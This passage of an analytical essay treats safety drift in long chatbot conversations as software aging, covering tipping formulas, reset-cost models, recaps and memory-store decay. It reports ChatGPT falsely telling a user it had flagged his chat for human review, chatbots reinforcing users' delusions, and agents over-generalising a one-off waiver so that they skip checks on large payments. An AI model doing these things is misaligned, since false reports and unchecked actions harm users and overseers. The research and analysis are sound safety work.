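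There is also an error in the mathematics of reminders. Dongre and colleagues give this limit on the distance from the stable level D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. In a long conversation the first term shrinks to nothing. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, and a distance can't be less than a negative number. This is the very case that they use to explain why strong reminders work.

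The idea can still work, because a steady reminder should lower the stable level of divergence rather than the distance from it. If the straight-line model holds with intercept a and a slope b between −1 and 0, a reminder of strength δ at every turn lowers that level from a/|b| to (a − δ)/|b|. Two reminders in ten turns would lower the divergence only temporarily, which fits the cases where drift resumed.

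### A formula for sudden change

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, think that a model can change abruptly after a long run of good output. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they attributed this to the AI's attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". In their 2026 paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, they turned this explanation into a formula that accounts for a longer conversation.

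Attention is the step in which a model decides how much each earlier piece of text should influence the next one. The model represents each piece as a vector and compares vectors with dot products, which are larger when two vectors point the same way. Johnson and Huo simplified this to one attention step and a few kinds of content. Let G be the average vector for good content, such as "the Earth is round", H the average for harmful or false content, and P₁, P₂ and so on the items in the conversation so far. The number of good items that the model produces before the first harmful one is

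n* = [ sum of (Pᵢ·G − Pᵢ·H) × exp(Pᵢ·G / T) ] / [ (G·H − G·G) × exp(G·G / T) ]

rounded up to a whole number, with zero as the minimum. T is a constant set by the model's design.

The numerator measures how strongly the existing conversation favours good output, and the denominator measures how much each new good item reduces that advantage. Good output can push a model towards harmful output because a dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, so G can have a larger dot product with a long vector H than with itself. When it doesn't, good output reinforces itself and the model never tips into harmful output.

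Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with two-dimensional vectors. The user's question is A = (0.4, −0.3), with G = (0.8, 0) and H = (0.9, 0.5). With T = 1, the question favours good output by 0.32 − 0.21 = 0.11, and each good item favours harmful output by 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08. After exponential weighting, the question adds 0.151 to the reserve and each good item removes 0.152. Suppose the user asks the question, introduces other content twice, and asks again.

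| Other content | Reserve from the two questions | Effect of the other content | Total reserve | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2), leaning towards harmful | 0.303 | −0.282 | 0.021 | 1 |
| (−0.2, −0.2), leaning away from it | 0.303 | +0.205 | 0.508 | 4 |

Garg and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate the time to exhaustion of a workstation's memory. The cause accumulates gradually, but the output stays good until the reserve runs out.

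However, the formula counts words or sentences within one reply, not turns of a conversation. Johnson and Huo tested it on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, using three prompts about whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would tip at once or later in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than always guessing "at once" would have.

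The test is also partly circular. Johnson and Huo predict immediate tipping if, after the model has produced one token, the context's dot product with H is at least as large as its dot product with G. Their token-level measure of whether immediate tipping occurred uses the same comparison. As a more independent check, they had Claude, Anthropic's model, judge the meaning of whole sentences. In 16 of 18 cases, Claude agreed with the token-level measure on whether harmful content appeared. But "harmful" included off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this small produce all the time.

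Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* covered the research after it appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model with several layers, tipping comes later as layers are added. None of this work tests whether the formula predicts the tipping turn in long conversations with a current chat agent.

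### Earlier bad replies, length and the latest message

Johnson and Huo studied real conversations, but didn't calculate any vectors. They used chat logs that Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 207,443 replies in 3,278 conversations. Johnson and Huo examined which factors predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable. An odds ratio of 2 means a factor doubles the odds of an undesirable reply, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

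| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of undesirable content so far | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable content in the user's latest message | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

They argue that this ordering rules out fatigue from length and any explanation based only on the latest message. The figures do suggest that content matters more than length, but can't establish the cause.

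Odds ratios for different kinds of factor aren't directly comparable. If the share of undesirable content runs from 0 to 1, the odds ratio of 4.73 is for a history made up entirely of undesirable content compared with one that has none. A rise from 10% to 20% would raise the odds by only 17%, much less than one undesirable message from the user does.

The mixing problem from survival curves also applies here. Suppose that in half of all conversations 30% of replies are undesirable throughout, and in the other half 5% are. The odds of an undesirable next reply are about eight times as high in the first group, so the share of earlier undesirable replies will predict the next one very well, even though no conversation changes. Johnson and Huo partly addressed this by shuffling the replies within each conversation. Undesirable replies were more clustered in the real order than in the shuffled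 ones, so something does persist from turn to turn. It could be the earlier replies or a subject the user keeps returning to.

The result for length is also ambiguous. If long conversations become risky because bad replies pile up in them, a regression that controls for bad replies will show no further effect of length. The odds ratio of 1.04 is therefore evidence against an effect of length alone, but not against aging through accumulated errors.

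Replacing the earlier concessions in saved conversations would separate these explanations, because it changes the model's replies but leaves the user's messages and the conversation's length nearly unchanged. Nobody seems to have published results for this edit and the other three on the same conversations.

### Telling the explanations apart

Gradual wear, levelling off, sudden change and a response to the latest message can all make an agent look less safe late in a conversation, but each would lead to different results in further tests.

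| Explanation | Risk of an unsafe reply as the conversation grows | Same last message in a fresh context | After several ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual wear | Keeps rising | Safer, by a margin that grows with age | Risk stays high |
| Levelling off | Rises at first, then stays steady | Safer, by about the same margin at turn 50 and turn 200 | Risk stays near its steady level |
| Sudden change | Low until one point, then high | Much safer, but only after that point | Risk stays high unless the new content pushes it back |
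| Response to the latest message | Follows the user's messages | Just as unsafe | Risk falls at once |

The results on the Assistant Axis mostly fit the last row, except for the passport request. Salmani and Lewis's results fit it less well, because the replies got worse even as the user's messages became safer. Their safe-response rates fell more slowly after the sixth reply, which looks more like levelling off, but conversations that stay unsafe after a first failure would produce the same pattern.

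An average over many conversations can't distinguish gradual wear from sudden change. Suppose ten conversations each switch from always safe to always unsafe, the first at turn 10, the second at turn 20, and so on up to turn 100. The average safe-response rate falls by ten points every ten turns, and a Mann-Kendall test would readily detect this steady decline, even though no single conversation declines gradually.

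To tell gradual degradation from a sudden change, a tester has to save one conversation's context at every turn and sample perhaps 50 replies to the same request from each saved copy. If the share of unsafe replies rises from 2% to 5% to 9%, the agent is degrading gradually. If it jumps from 2% to 80% between turns 41 and 42, the tester should look at what entered the context at turn 41.

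## Deciding when to reset the conversation

If an agent's hazard rises as a conversation grows, a fresh context should lower it. But every reset inconveniences the user, so an operator needs to know how long to wait before resetting. For the Patriot battery, restarting the computer every eight hours would have been a useful rule.

### A model with four states

Huang and colleagues divided the life of a program into four states. It begins in a robust state, where it doesn't fail. It eventually enters a failure-probable state, where it still works but could fail. It then moves either to a failure state, which ends with a repair, or to a rejuvenation state, which ends with a restart. Both lead back to the robust state.

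In a conversation, the robust state is a fresh context, and the failure-probable state might be a context that contains a harmful concession. The match isn't perfect because an agent can give an unsafe reply to the first message.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the chance of leaving each state stays constant over time. Suppose a conversation has a 2% chance per turn of slipping into the failure-probable state and, once there, a 2% chance per turn of failing. Although neither chance changes, the conversation's hazard rises from about 0.3% at turn 10 to 1% at turn 50 and 1.6% at turn 200, because an older conversation is more likely to have slipped already.

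The best policy depends on whether the operator can see the slip. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) showed that an operator who sees every slip should reset either immediately or never, because waiting gains nothing when the risk of failure is constant. Suppose a reset counts as a loss of 1 and a failure as a loss of 50. Resetting immediately is better here, since it happens once every 50 turns on average, for an average loss of 0.02 per turn. Never resetting would be better only if a bad context took more than 2,450 turns on average to cause a failure.

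An operator who can't detect when safety has degraded has to reset the conversation after a fixed number of turns. Resetting about every 12 turns works best, with a loss of 0.19 per turn, compared with 0.50 for never resetting.

Engineers use both kinds of policy. The Apache web server uses a fixed age, replacing its processes after they have handled a certain number of requests. Other systems restart when measurements suggest that memory is about to run out. For a chat agent, the warning sign could be a judge's score or an alert like the one Li and colleagues built for wrong answers. The 0.02 figure assumes a perfect warning that always comes before the failure. Real alerts are sometimes wrong, but the gap between 0.02 and 0.19 is wide enough that even a mediocre alert might be better than a fixed age.

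### Calculating the best age

To compare fixed ages, we can treat the agent's life as a series of stretches. Each stretch ends at the first failure or at a planned reset at age T, whichever comes first, and the next one starts from zero. The long-run cost per turn is the average cost of a stretch divided by its average length:

C(T) = [c_r × S(T) + c_f × (1 − S(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

Here c_r is the cost of a reset and c_f is the cost of a failure, including the restart that follows. A stretch reaches its planned reset with probability S(T) and fails first with probability 1 − S(T). The integral is the average length of a stretch. Maintenance engineers use this formula for many kinds of equipment. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies it to replacing computers in space.

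Suppose the time to a safety failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 100 turns. The hazard at turn t is then 2t/10,000, which is 0.2% at turn 10 and 1% at turn 50. With c_r = 1 and c_f = 50, the costs are as follows.

| Planned reset at turn | Chance of failing first | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.15 |
| 14 | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.15 |
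| 30 | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.43 |
| Never | 100% | 0.56 |

The best age is about 14 turns, at a quarter of the cost of never resetting. Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero shows why:

(c_f − c_r) × h(T) = C(T)

The left side is the expected extra cost to the operator of continuing for one more turn, and the right side is the average cost per turn. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the left side is smaller. At turn 10, the left side is 49 × 0.2% ≈ 0.10, below the average of 0.15. At turn 20, it is 0.20, above the average, so the reset is overdue.

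Resetting at any age from 10 to 20 turns keeps the cost within 7% of the minimum, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of the best age. Even that requires data on failures. In simulations by Dohi and colleagues, the estimated best time kept fluctuating until they had about 50 failures. In the Weibull example, a tester who ran every conversation for 30 turns would need about 580 conversations to see 50 failures. Dohi and colleagues' method also requires a failure time for every run, but most conversations end without a failure, so a tester would have to adapt the method for censoring.

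Two of the formula's assumptions fit servers better than conversations. Everyone notices when a server crashes, but a user may not realise that a reply was unsafe, in which case the conversation continues and its hazard keeps rising. If failures go unnoticed and don't themselves change the risk, the cost per turn becomes

c_r / T + c_f × (T/100)² / T

This still gives 0.14 at 14 turns, but it gives 0.51 instead of 0.43 at 100 turns and about 1.0 at 200. Planned resets therefore help more when nobody is watching for failures.

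The formula also assumes that the user never ends the conversation. If a conversation would end at turn 20, never resetting it has an expected cost of 50 × 3.9%, or about 1.96. A reset at turn 14 lowers the expected cost of failures to 1.15 but adds 1 for the reset, for a total of 2.15. An operator who expects most conversations to be short should set the limit later than the formula gives.

### When no planned reset pays

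The same comparison shows what happens without aging. Rearranged, the cost per turn is

C(T) = c_r / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt + (c_f − c_r) × (average hazard up to age T)

If the hazard is constant or falling, its value at age T is never above its average so far. The loss from the next turn is therefore always less than C(T), and the operator should always continue.

If the hazard is a constant 1.13% per turn, which gives the same average time to failure as the Weibull example, the average loss per turn is 0.56 without resets and 0.63 with a reset every 14 turns. The resets add to the loss because they don't prevent any failures.

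Planned resets do much worse when the hazard falls over time. With shape 0.7 and the same scale, never resetting gives a loss of about 0.40 per turn, while resetting every 14 turns gives about 0.99, because each reset returns the agent to the period when failure is most likely. The pooled hazard in Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow experiment fell after the first step. If the hazard within a single conversation did the same, frequent resets would cause more failures.

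*A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that a server's failure rate settles to a constant when the system has no resource leaks, but rises as leaks accumulate.

A rising hazard doesn't guarantee that a reset pays either. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives a condition under which there is exactly one best age, namely a hazard that keeps rising without limit. If the hazard levels off, as Dongre and colleagues argued that drift does, a planned reset pays only if

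final hazard × average time to failure > c_f / (c_f − c_r)

When a failure is 50 times as bad as a reset, even a small rise in the hazard justifies resetting, because the final hazard only has to exceed 1.02 times the overall failure rate. When a failure is only twice as bad, the final hazard has to be more than double that rate.

### Changing the inputs

No published study appears to report all the inputs for a current chat agent, so the table shows how the answer changes with them. Each row changes one input of the Weibull example.

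| Change | Best reset age | Cost per turn | Cost with no planned reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Failure costs 10 | 34 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Failure costs 500 | 4 or 5 | 0.45 | 5.64 |
| Scale of 50 turns | 7 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| Scale of 200 turns | 29 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Shape 1.2 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Shape 3 | 22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The best reset age is proportional to the scale, so an agent that lasts twice as long needs half as many resets. With shape 2, the best age is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the failure cost, so a failure cost 100 times as high makes resets about ten times as frequent.

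The shape affects the benefit of resetting more than it affects the best age to reset. A reset every 15 turns is about right for both shape 1.2 and shape 2, but it saves 24% at shape 1.2 and 75% at shape 2. An operator who is sure of the costs but not the shape therefore knows roughly when to reset, but not whether resetting is worthwhile.

The failure cost is partly a moral judgment. If the user spends three minutes explaining things again after a reset, a failure cost of 50 makes a failure equivalent to two and a half hours of the user's time. That might be fair for a deleted file that the user can rebuild. It's absurdly low for a missed suicide risk, but a failure cost of 5,000 lowers the best age to between one and two turns. This effectively rules out conversation, because the formula includes the harm a long conversation can do but not the good. An operator could correct this by adding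 the value of continuity to c_r.

### What a reset leaves behind

Even on servers, a restart doesn't always make the program as good as new, although Huang and colleagues assumed it does. Tech Briefs describes a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. A restarted server may have fallen behind the others and can't work at full capacity until it catches up.

A new chat may not fully restore the agent. The memory store persists unless somebody clears it, a recap may carry old mistakes into the new context, and the user still has the same aims.

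If every new chat behaves as though it had already run for 10 turns, the best interval in the Weibull example is still about 14 turns, but the cost rises from 0.14 to 0.24 per turn. If each reset instead removes only half of the agent's current age, the best interval shortens to about 8 turns and the cost is again about 0.24. An imperfect reset can therefore still be useful, but the best interval depends on what it leaves behind. If something that no reset removes keeps growing, such as a set of false memories, the hazard will eventually rise however often the user starts a new chat.

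Dohi and colleagues also studied a program that still needs a restart after a failure has been repaired. The chat equivalent is an agent that apologises for an unsafe reply and carries on with the reply still in its context. Because recovering from a failure then takes both a repair and a restart, planned restarts should come sooner. In one simulated example, where the average time to failure was about 0.82, the best restart time fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

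A tester can check how complete a reset is by sending the same difficult requests to a fresh agent and to one that has just been reset. If the fresh agent responds safely to 97% of them and the reset agent to 94%, the reset has left something harmful behind.

### Limits, suggestions, recaps and reminders

An operator has several ways to act on a reset policy, and some of them don't involve a reset.

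| Action | What happens to the old text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hard turn limit | The agent loses all of it | It interrupts every long conversation, including safe ones |
| Suggested new chat | The agent loses it if the user agrees | The users who most need a reset may refuse |
| New chat with a recap | A summary replaces it | The summary may omit a warning or repeat a mistake |
| Periodic restatement of facts | It all stays | The cause of the aging stays too |

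Microsoft set a hard limit on conversation length in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to Bing search. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day because very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context. According to Search Engine Journal, problems had appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions, so the cap left a wide margin. *Bing Unbound* recounts that Microsoft soon raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day.

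In the Weibull example, a five-turn cap would be the best choice if a failure were about 400 times as bad as a reset. That ratio is plausible for a search engine. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so few people would have lost much from the cap. But the announcement gave no failure rates by turn, so it doesn't show that five was the right number or that the cap worked. The same limit would be unworkable for a chat agent that people use for long projects.

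Suggesting a reset is gentler than forcing one, but its effect depends on how often users accept. If the agent suggests a new chat every 14 turns and users accept half the time, regardless of how the conversation is going, the cost in the Weibull example is about 0.22 per turn. This is worse than the 0.14 of a compulsory reset but much better than 0.56. But acceptance probably depends on the conversation. A user who has become attached to a particular chat, or is close to getting a forbidden answer, has a strong reason to refuse.

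Recaps have better experimental support, though for accuracy rather than safety. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing a Python function or solving a maths problem. A simulated user gave the requirements either all in one message or one at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average when they came one at a time. Laban and colleagues also tested ways of repeating the requirements, using two models and four of the tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

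| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message, in a new chat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, then a recap of all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A recap in the same chat recovered about half of the loss. When given the same requirements in a new chat, the model scored another 14 to 18 points higher, even though it had only one attempt there and several in the longer conversation. The old text evidently did harm that a complete restatement couldn't undo. Laban and colleagues blame this partly on models relying too much on their own earlier attempts. In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 31 when they gave their first full answer within the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. A premature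 wrong answer that stays in the context and spoils later ones is an error in the software-aging sense.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation for the drop, that the model misjudges what the user wants when the request arrives in pieces. This may well account for part of it, since a recap that clearly stated the user's wishes did help. But it doesn't easily explain why the same clear statement worked better in a new chat.

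These results favour resetting a conversation after something goes wrong over resetting it at a fixed age. Performance was already much lower when the user split the requirements over just two messages, and splitting them over eight lowered it only a little more. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they've told it, then take the result to a new chat. Newer models still need resets. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, although some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

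No one has tested whether a new chat with a recap also restores refusals. A recap written for accuracy should preserve all the user's requirements, so if one of them is a harmful goal, the new chat will start with that goal stated clearly. But the agent's earlier concessions will be gone, and a harmful request may be easier to recognise when it is no longer spread over many messages.

Periodic restatement is the least disruptive of the four because it leaves the conversation intact. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared it with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. They created nine fictional users and ran each through one 12-turn conversation per policy, 27 in all. Two OpenAI models, which didn't see the intervention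 prompts, then judged how far the agent had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

Periodic grounding, which brings the conversation back to established facts at intervals, lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value was 0.0078, which is 4 of the 512 ways to assign signs to the nine paired differences. It would have been 2 in 512 if all nine users had done better with grounding, so the result implies that eight did better and one tied or did slightly worse, which is quite consistent for such a small study.

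However, grounding did no better than the single safety instruction. The difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 against it. If one sentence at the start works as well as repeated reminders, an operator should prefer it because it doesn't interrupt the conversation. But 12 turns may be too few for the instruction to lose its effect, and Liu and colleagues scored whole conversations, so their scores can't show whether one policy was starting to do better by the end. A simple text classifier could also identify the policy from the agent's replies 56% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the judges may have noticed a difference in style. No conversation in the pilot was reset, so it's unknown whether a reset would have done better than grounding or the single instruction.

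An initial instruction doesn't always help much. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o in advance that users might not give all the information at once, its average score rose by only one point. That instruction addressed a different problem from the pilot's, so there is little reason to expect either result to predict the other.

An agent can also restate facts only when a warning sign appears. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an intervention that responds to the state of a conversation as it runs, without retraining the model. It reduced the tendency of conversations to amplify delusion-related language. Like a reset triggered by a warning sign, such a reminder depends on how the conversation is going, but a false alarm adds only one unnecessary sentence instead of erasing the whole history.

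True facts are only a partial remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot always chooses the evidence that best supports what the user already believes. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made delusional spirals less common but didn't eliminate them, because carefully chosen truths can support a false belief. The reminders therefore have to include facts that count against the user's belief, which a sycophantic agent may leave out.

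### Interrupting a user in distress

A reset is a nuisance for most users, but for someone who has just written about wanting to die, it could mean that the only listener they have found stops replying or asks what they would like to talk about. The reset may also remove from the conversation the disclosure that should make the agent careful.

This raises c_r in the formula. If a reset does 30 units of harm instead of 1 and a failure still does 50, the best reset age in the Weibull example moves from 14 turns to about 140, and resetting then reduces the harm by only about 1%. No planned reset helps if it does as much harm as the failure it's meant to prevent.

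However, an unsafe reply is also more harmful to a user in distress. If a reset and an unsafe reply are both 30 times as harmful to that user, the ratio between the two harms is unchanged and the best age for a reset is again 14 turns. An operator therefore can't use the formula to decide whether vulnerable users need more resets or fewer without estimating how much worse each outcome is for them. An operator who sets one turn limit for everyone is assuming that the ratio is the same for all users, and there is no evidence that it is.

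Whether to reset probably also depends on the kind of distress. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat transcripts from 19 people who had severe delusional episodes, and finds that the users and the chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs over long conversations. A reset could help by removing the chatbot's contribution, though the user would still bring the belief to the new chat. In a suicidal crisis without delusions, the chatbot may be responding well, and a reset would then interrupt help that was working. The paper calls for research on how refusals and corrections affect deluded users, and the effects of forced resets need to be studied too.

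An operator can reduce the harm of a reset by choosing when it happens. *Rejuvenation with Workload Migration* (2010) adds a preparing state to the restart model, in which a server hands over its remaining work before restarting. A chat agent could similarly finish the current subject, offer a recap and suggest a new chat when the user returns after a break. If the user is in danger, the agent should postpone the reset and direct them to a crisis line or another person. Meanwhile, it can use a reminder to counter the effects of the long history.

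The wording of the reset notice also matters. "This chat has reached its limit" does none of what clinical guidance recommends for psychosis. That guidance, cited in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), is to acknowledge what the person is experiencing without agreeing with the delusion, and to redirect them towards coping, safety and professional support.

Whatever the agent says about the handover must also be true. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines the chats of Allan Brooks, whose delusions of saving the world ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks realised this and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. If an agent ends a chat by falsely promising a distressed user that a person will follow up, the user may wait instead of looking for help elsewhere.

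## Pruning and summarising memory without losing safety information

A new chat starts with an empty context, but an agent with a memory store usually copies stored notes into it before answering the first message. If those notes are part of what made the agent less safe, the new chat will have the same problem. Deleting the whole store would fix this, but it would also delete the user's restrictions and any record that the user has been in danger. To get the benefit of a reset without these losses, an operator has to treat different kinds of memory differently.

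### Old notes in a new chat

Even notes from harmless sessions can make an agent unsafe later, as Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap*. They gave models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated task that had much higher stakes, such as a large payment, and where checking first would have revealed a problem.

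Without a note, the models skipped the check in fewer than 1% of runs. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because every session began with the relevant note, whereas a real memory store may hold hundreds of notes and the agent might not retrieve the relevant one. The comparison is still sound, because each session was new and only the note differed.

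The user had waived confirmation for a single clean-up, but the models usually recorded this as a standing rule. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. When the agent received the raw transcript instead of a note, it skipped the check in 10 to 60% of runs, which was usually less often than with a note. Keeping the user's exact words therefore helps, but a model can still apply an accurate record too widely. How broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often the agent misbehaved, so an operator can't find the dangerous notes just by reading them.

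### Restarting one part of a system

Software engineers have faced a similar choice with servers. Restarting a whole server clears its errors but interrupts every user, so Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot*, restarted only the component that had failed. They rebuilt an online auction site from small components, such as one for placing bids and another for browsing. They kept all the important data outside these components, with accounts and bids in a database and users' current session selections in a separate store, so a component could restart without losing that data.

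In one experiment, Candea and colleagues introduced three faults into the site while 500 simulated users were active. Restarting the main server process took about 19 seconds each time, and 11,752 requests failed in total. Restarting only the affected components took less than a second each time, and 233 requests failed, a reduction of 98%. The recovery program tried the smallest restart first and moved on to larger ones only if failures continued. Small restarts caused so little disruption that restarting the wrong component by mistake hardly mattered.

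For a chat agent, a partial restart could mean deleting one bad note or replacing one summary, and emptying the whole memory store only if that didn't help. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* requires a clear boundary around what any restart will lose. A summary that mixes the user's job, the state of a project and a rule about deleting files has no such boundary, because removing one of these means rewriting the rest.

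Related notes also have to stay together. If a memory store holds a rule ("ask before deleting files") and an exception ("no need to ask about the temporary folder today"), deleting only the rule leaves a permission that the agent may apply too widely. Candea and colleagues faced a similar problem with components that referred to each other, and restarted them as a group.

A restart doesn't repair false data that it leaves in place. When Candea and colleagues inserted plausible but wrong values, for example by swapping two users' IDs, restarting a component got the site working again, but someone often had to correct the database by hand. Restarting the whole process was no better. A false memory is the same kind of fault, and it will return in every new chat until somebody corrects it.

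### How a memory store ages

In May 2026, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues) introduced AgingBench, which tracks an agent's memory over many sessions. The benchmark's revised version compares ten memory systems, using six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiments, each history has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The user talks with an assistant about everyday matters, such as a household budget or a software project, and mentions test facts in the first eight sessions.

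One of these facts is the user's library membership number. Later sessions mention an uncle's number and a cousin's, which the agent could confuse with the user's. Zhu and colleagues asked the agent for the facts at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50 and used a program to compare its answers with an answer key. They measured four kinds of aging.

| Kind of aging | What goes wrong | How they measured the loss |
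|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shortening or rewriting the memory drops a fact | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent uses an outdated value | Share of changed values for which the agent gave another version |
| Maintenance | An operation on the store removes facts | Extra share of facts missing after a change of model, compared with a run without the change |

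The next table gives the first three losses for five of the systems. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o-mini and the second for the newer GPT-6-luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval (keeps every message and searches them) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| SimpleMem (extracts short items and searches them) | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.09 |
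| Notebook that the model edits itself | 0.76, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.06 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 0.88, 0.56 | 0.15, 0.21 | 0.56, 0.13 |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.04 |

The rewritten summary lost 88% of the facts with GPT-4o-mini and 56% with GPT-6-luna. Plain retrieval lost none, but its accuracy fell by 37 points with both models as similar entries accumulated. The stronger model didn't reduce this drop because it can't use a message the search doesn't return. It did help a great deal with the notebook, which the model writes itself.

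The table is misleading in making summaries look fairly resistant to interference, because Zhu and colleagues measured interference only on facts still in memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten summary had kept only about 17 of 144 facts by session 50. The heavy compression losses partly reflect a tight length limit, which held each summary to about 2% of the word count of the history it replaced. An agent whose history still fits in its context may do best without compression. With the whole history in context, GPT-6-luna answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50.

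Two of the recorded losses show how arbitrary pruning and summarising can be. One user named a favourite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. GPT-6-luna kept the brand in its summary, but by session 30 the brand had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then exceeded its limit even after a second attempt to shorten it, so the software cut off the end, including the brand. In the other case, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and kept five.

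### Finding where the memory fails

A wrong answer can come from a fault in writing the memory, retrieving it or using it. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, the agent used its own memory and its own search. They then replaced the search with a perfect one, known as an oracle, which returned every relevant item in the store. Finally, they bypassed the store as well and gave the agent the relevant original messages. Suppose its accuracy in these three conditions is 60%, 75% and 98%. Then

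retrieval error = 75 − 60 = 15 points

writing error = 98 − 75 = 23 points

use error = 100 − 98 = 2 points

Better notes would help this agent more than a better search. When a memory such as a summary is put into the context whole, there is no search to replace, so Zhu and colleagues checked whether its text still contained the fact.

In one test, a user's budget app worked with a bank called ZephyrBank, and someone else's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked for the user's bank at session 50, six of seven memory systems gave the wrong one. A perfect search corrected three of these errors. Improving the search could not have fixed the other three, which needed the original messages because the systems' stores no longer connected ZephyrBank with the user's app. One store had a note that "it" worked with StarlingBank, without saying what "it" was.

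Changing the model that maintains the memory store can cause it to lose facts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that wrote to the store at session 30 but kept the same model for answering questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had built a store that kept the latest session and a summary of older ones. After the newer Haiku 5.5 took over, the share of facts missing at session 50 was 64 percentage points higher than in a parallel run without the change.

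Haiku 5.5 was evidently worse at this job. When it maintained such a store from the beginning, 88% of the facts were missing by session 50, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. Changing models can also help. GPT-4o-mini's notebook kept 21 percentage points more of its facts after GPT-6-luna took over. Changing models made little difference to systems that searched stored messages or items. An operator who uses summaries should therefore treat a model upgrade as a risk to the memory, even if the new model is better at most other things.

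### What the same faults would do to a safety restriction

AgingBench tests whether an agent can recall names and numbers, not whether it refuses a harmful request or obeys a restriction. But the same faults could affect a restriction, such as a user's instruction in session 3, "Never delete anything in the archive folder without asking me."

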